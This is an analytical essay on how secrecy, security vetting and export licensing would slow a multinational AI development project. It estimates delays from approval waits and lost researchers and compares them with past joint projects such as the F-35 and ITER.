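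The highest levels would also change how people work. Belfield describes government sites where staff work in cramped, windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and can't use ordinary office software such as Slack. Vetting can extend to their sex lives, and they may need permission to attend a conference abroad. Many such sites employ only citizens of the host country. A multinational project would have to replace that rule with some arrangement for member countries to recognise each other's security clearances.

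RAND has proposed five matching levels for research secrets. A project could reach a high level for its weights and a much lower one for its methods, because securing a data centre doesn't stop researchers from talking. It could divide knowledge of its methods among separate teams so that nobody knew all of them, but researchers often need to know what other teams have tried.

### Paying for a model that a member can't inspect

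A country in a lower tier could reasonably object that it was paying for something it couldn't examine, as F-35 partners did when the United States refused them the source code. It would have more to worry about with an AI model, because the host could train the model to be loyal to one country. MacAskill's draft treaty would forbid this, but a member that could only ask the model questions would struggle to tell whether the host had complied.

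The Centre for Future Generations offers a partial answer, which is to charge full members substantially more than partial ones. It also wants openness by default, with published safety assessments and two independent boards of experts. Leaders could end a programme whose staff hid information without a security reason. But the boards would report to the member countries' representatives, and only full members would have voting rights, so partial members would have to rely on experts who answer to others.

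Belfield replies that allies can bargain before they join, complain afterwards and leave if unhappy. They also have things the United States needs, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. This leverage is greatest at the start. A country that has already paid billions, sent its best researchers and closed its own programme has much less to gain by leaving, and it might leave without a copy of the model.

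MacAskill proposes letting countries outside the founding group buy a stake, receive a share of the profits, vote and buy advanced chips. Even countries that stayed out would get some of the profits and cheap, restricted use of the models if they agreed not to train large models themselves. These benefits are good reasons to join, but they don't include a share of the key or access to the shutdown switches.

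Tapestry's organisers think promises of this kind are too weak. At a planning workshop in Paris in May 2026, Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic said the project wanted to enforce sovereignty "through the architecture and not just policy", according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. A partner that already has the model doesn't depend on anyone's promise to keep supplying it. Partners would also be able to review each change to the shared model and reverse it. This design is the most convincing reply to the objection, but it works only for a model that is safe to give to every partner.

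The Centre for Future Generations expects a joint project to publish its early models for anyone to use, license more dangerous ones to selected firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers. Partial members would therefore lose the chance to inspect the models when they became powerful enough to harm those members. The project could let partial members' inspectors test these models at the central site without taking a copy home. The inspectors would need security clearances, and they would still go home knowing some of the project's research secrets.

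## How much would secrecy slow a joint AI project?

Getting security clearances for inspectors and agreeing on who may see what would take time. Nobody can measure how much, because no group of governments has yet built an advanced AI model together. But we can estimate it roughly by asking which parts of the work would have to wait for permission, how often, and for how long.

### Which waits would recur

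Apart from renewals, each new employee goes through vetting once, and much of it can happen while they work out their notice or while builders finish the data centre. A late clearance is therefore a smaller problem than a refusal, or a good researcher who never applies. Belfield expects the strictest security levels to severely damage recruitment and retention, and to slow research. Government sites often turn away people with close relatives in hostile countries, which could rule out many of the Chinese-born researchers now working in the United States. William MacAskill is more hopeful about Americans. In a note for Forethought, he suggests that the best of them might put up with tiresome security for an international project, though they would be reluctant to work for a purely national one.

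Research results would have to move between sites throughout the project. Suppose a team in Britain finds a way to train models with a tenth less computing power, and a team in Japan is about to start a large training run. If the method is controlled technology, the Japanese team can wait for permission, start without the improvement, or use its own chips to rediscover the method. F-35 suppliers and British atomic scientists faced similar choices, but an AI project might face them every few weeks. A blanket licence like the one Los Alamos obtained for ITER would replace most of these waits with one wait at the start.

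Debugging is harder to plan for, because nobody can apply in advance for permission to fix an unknown fault. Engineers watch a training run's "loss", a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Suppose the loss jumps one night at a data centre in Canada, where the local staff are allowed to read the machines' error logs but not the training code. They can replace a faulty chip. If the fault is in the code, they have to describe the symptoms to someone elsewhere who is allowed to see it, while the project either leaves thousands of chips idle or carries on and risks wasting the computation. This could happen many times in one run, and how long each stoppage lasted would depend mostly on whether someone with full access was awake and on site.

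Secret information can move quickly if officials prepare for it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a system the American government set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But CRITIC served a single government, and countries setting up a multinational version would first have to agree on who could receive which information.

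Members would negotiate the founding agreement once, though that could take years, as it did for the F-35. They would then have to agree on the release of every important model. A government that has seen only a summary of the safety tests may refuse to vote until it gets the full results, and the members would have to decide whether to share them.

Agreeing on criteria beforehand would help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan of Anthropic is keen to collaborate on such measures but notes that loss doesn't cover the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. So members would probably still argue about individual models. Some of the resulting delay might be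 welcome. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable as AI becomes more powerful.

### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a project plans to finish a model in 24 months, and ten transfers of code or research lie on its critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay postpones the finish. Each transfer waits 45 days for approval, and the teams spend half of that time on other necessary work. The waits add 10 × 45 × ½ = 225 days, or 31 per cent of the plan. If one blanket approval covered all ten transfers and took 90 days, and the teams had no other work to do during that time, it would add 90 days, or 12 per cent.

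These inputs are assumptions, and the few documented waits vary widely. The State Department recently took an average of 16.6 days to process British and Australian requests that fell outside the AUKUS exemption, not counting the time companies spent preparing them. British firms working on the F-35 reported waits of six to nine months.

| Approvals on the critical path | Days added | Share of a 24-month plan |
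|---|---|---|
| Ten, at 16.6 days each | 83 | 11% |
| Ten, at 45 days each | 225 | 31% |
| Ten, at six months each | about 910 | 125% |
| One blanket approval, at 90 days | 90 | 12% |

At the speed the F-35 suppliers described, the waits would add more time than the whole plan allows. A sensible project would instead divide the work so that fewer results had to cross a border, as the space station partners did, but it would lose some of the benefit of working together.

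At the State Department's recent speed, ten separate licences would take slightly less time than the blanket approval. The blanket approval would be better if separate licences took more than 18 days each, or if there were more than ten transfers, which seems likely in research that changes from week to week. The project could also apply for it before hiring most of its staff, so that much of the 90 days passed while the data centres were still being built.

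Losing researchers could delay a project as much as waiting for licences. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which progress in AI software is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45. If security rules kept away a third of the researchers and computing power stayed the same, progress would slow to (2/3)^0.55, or 80 per cent of its previous speed. A 24-month plan would then take 30 months. That delay is about as long as four consecutive 45-day waits for licences, but it would not appear in any licensing office's records. The model treats researchers as interchangeable. It also counts work done by AI as labour, so a project that left most of its research to AI would slow down less.

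### What rivals would gain in the meantime

Other laboratories would keep improving their methods during the delay. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that better algorithms accounted for a large part of recent gains in AI ability, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, meaning how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls. They used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, and related ability to computation with the equation

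C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's ability, F is the computation used to train it, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Llama models, chosen because the developers had trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

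At that rate, a project that gained nothing for 225 days would fall behind by a factor of 6^(225/365), or about 3.0, and one that waited 90 days by a factor of about 1.6. In the first case, the project would need three times its rivals' computation to train an equally good model. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, that is about four months of progress by the leading models. MacAskill wants his international project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so the ten waits could cancel out a threefold advantage.

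Both factors are upper bounds for waits of that length, because the project would still make some progress while it waited. A team waiting for one result can run other experiments, the other sites can keep working, and everyone can read what outsiders publish.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and at fiftyfold the 225-day wait would put the project behind by a factor of 11. Progress may also have sped up since. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 if it includes other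 companies' models. If algorithmic efficiency grew twice as fast, it would improve 36-fold a year, and the two waits would put the project behind by factors of about 9 and 2.4.

A fixed wait also holds up more work when research is faster. Cotra (2026) guesses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast as they used to. If she is right, a 45-day wait for a licence now holds up as much of their work as a 450-day wait once did. Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI and more to computing power for experiments, which a missing licence would interrupt less.

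A secret may lose its value before a long review ends. In 2025, Ho and colleagues found the ten best models so close together that their makers were probably only a few months apart. Officials who took six months to approve a transfer might be protecting something that several rivals had already worked out.

### Subtracting the secrecy that every laboratory has

Working with other countries would not cause all of this delay, because private companies keep secrets too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A national project would add vetting and guarded sites. Belfield ranks it as the most secure, followed by an allied project and then a private one.

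A joint project adds export licences, decisions about what each government may see, and negotiations over release. If a national project needed 20 days of internal review for each of the ten transfers in the estimate, the joint project's 45-day waits would make it 125 days slower than the national project, not 225. The difference could be much smaller if most of the staff worked at one site, with clearances that every member accepted and a single export licence.

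### Who should join, and what should they share?

Limiting membership to close allies would avoid many of the hardest approvals. The Five Eyes countries already share highly sensitive intelligence, and the AUKUS exemption covers many transfers between three of them. However, staff from countries outside the group might still need licences. MacAskill also expects a small group to reach agreement faster, with other countries joining later. He admits that the nine founding countries he proposes are unrepresentative and that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population.

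Another approach is to let members use a model without giving them its weights, so that the project has fewer sites to guard. This suits members who mainly want a service, but does little for those who supply researchers, because researchers need the code and experimental results. It also exposes members to the kind of shutdown that Anthropic's foreign users experienced in June 2026.

A joint project that published most of its research would avoid the need for many export licences, because American export rules exempt research results that scientists intend to publish. Chatham House, a London think tank, sets out the case for an AI safety institute modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Such an institute could produce model reliability tests and auditing tools that companies have little reason to pay for, and its openness might attract academics who don't want to work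 for a technology firm.

A joint AI project would probably not control the most capable models, and companies might not tell it how their models work. It might need copies of those models to test them properly, and it would then have to keep the copies secure. Openness is therefore easiest for safety research that doesn't need the newest models. Publishing better training methods would give them to every rival, including governments that the members distrust.

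A country working alone would not have to decide what to disclose to foreign partners or put decisions to a joint vote. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. MacAskill concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic and so might fall behind competitors. If the United States cared only about secrecy and quick decisions, it would probably do better alone.

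If the United States ran its own project instead, it would have to pay the whole cost and would still need equipment and chips from abroad. Belfield notes that Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies dominate important parts of the chip supply chain, and that allies shut out of a national project could put those resources into one of their own. He doubts this would be easy for them, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection. But losing access to new chips would probably slow an American project much more than licensing would slow a joint one. MacAskill also worries that a country that controlled AGI alone could become a dictatorship.

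A project could combine several of these approaches. A few close allies could build the models at one or two sites, other countries could use them remotely, and anyone could read most of the safety research. This arrangement would need few licences after the first. The countries with only remote use would be worst off, because they would have to trust what the builders told them about the models.

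### More people to find mistakes, and more to leak

Secrecy can also make a project's decisions worse. Belfield argues that it suppresses debate and leaves nobody to check the facts. He blames it in part for Cold War panics such as the American "missile gap" and the Soviet fear of falling behind in biological weapons. Those were misjudgements about an enemy, so they are weaker evidence about engineering decisions. The Astro-E2 satellite is a more relevant example, because confusion over export rules kept its team from sharing data that might have helped.

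Secrecy can make claims about AI progress harder to check. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, while Tadepalli puts the share below half. Cotra points out that Anthropic had METR's reasons redacted, so outsiders can't test them against Tadepalli's.

MacAskill raises the opposite concern, that more participants could make security harder. A reviewer from another country might find a serious error, but might also be a spy, as Klaus Fuchs was on the Manhattan Project. Having the reviewers work at the host's site would reduce the security risk, because hackers would have no additional site to attack.

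The members would have to ensure that such reviewers could speak up. Belfield wants strong protection for whistleblowers, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving each dissenter a representative so that the dissenter can stay anonymous. The project's founding agreement would also have to say which country's law protected the reviewers. With those protections, the better checking is probably worth the extra risk for decisions about safety and release. Giving every member's staff all of the training methods is harder to justify.

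### How well do the older projects fit?

Belfield considers the F-35 a better model for a joint AI project than CERN, the space station or ITER, because those three have few military uses, though he notes that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget. An AI project could give its members much of what they paid for with fewer transfers than the F-35 needed, because an official in Norway can use an AI model running in Texas, whereas Norway's pilots need the aircraft in Norway. But governments have good reason to be stricter about model weights than about almost any aircraft part, because a thief needs only enough chips to run stolen weights but would still have to build an aircraft from stolen drawings.

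Britain's experience after 1946 is a poor guide to how long a partner shut out of an AI project would take to catch up. Britain had to build reactors and chemical plants, which took years even where its scientists knew what to do. A country that already had chips and experienced researchers might rediscover a training method in months, though a few months matter far more in AI than they did in the atomic programme.

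The older projects also lasted much longer. A delay of 225 days is 3 per cent of a 20-year programme, and at ITER the delays from cracked pipes and faulty welds could easily have masked those from a few late licences. Chatham House expects AI infrastructure to grow much faster than past scientific megaprojects because operators can add chips and servers in modules, although chips are scarce and data centres still take time to build. If the machines are ready within months, a late licence is more likely to delay the whole project.
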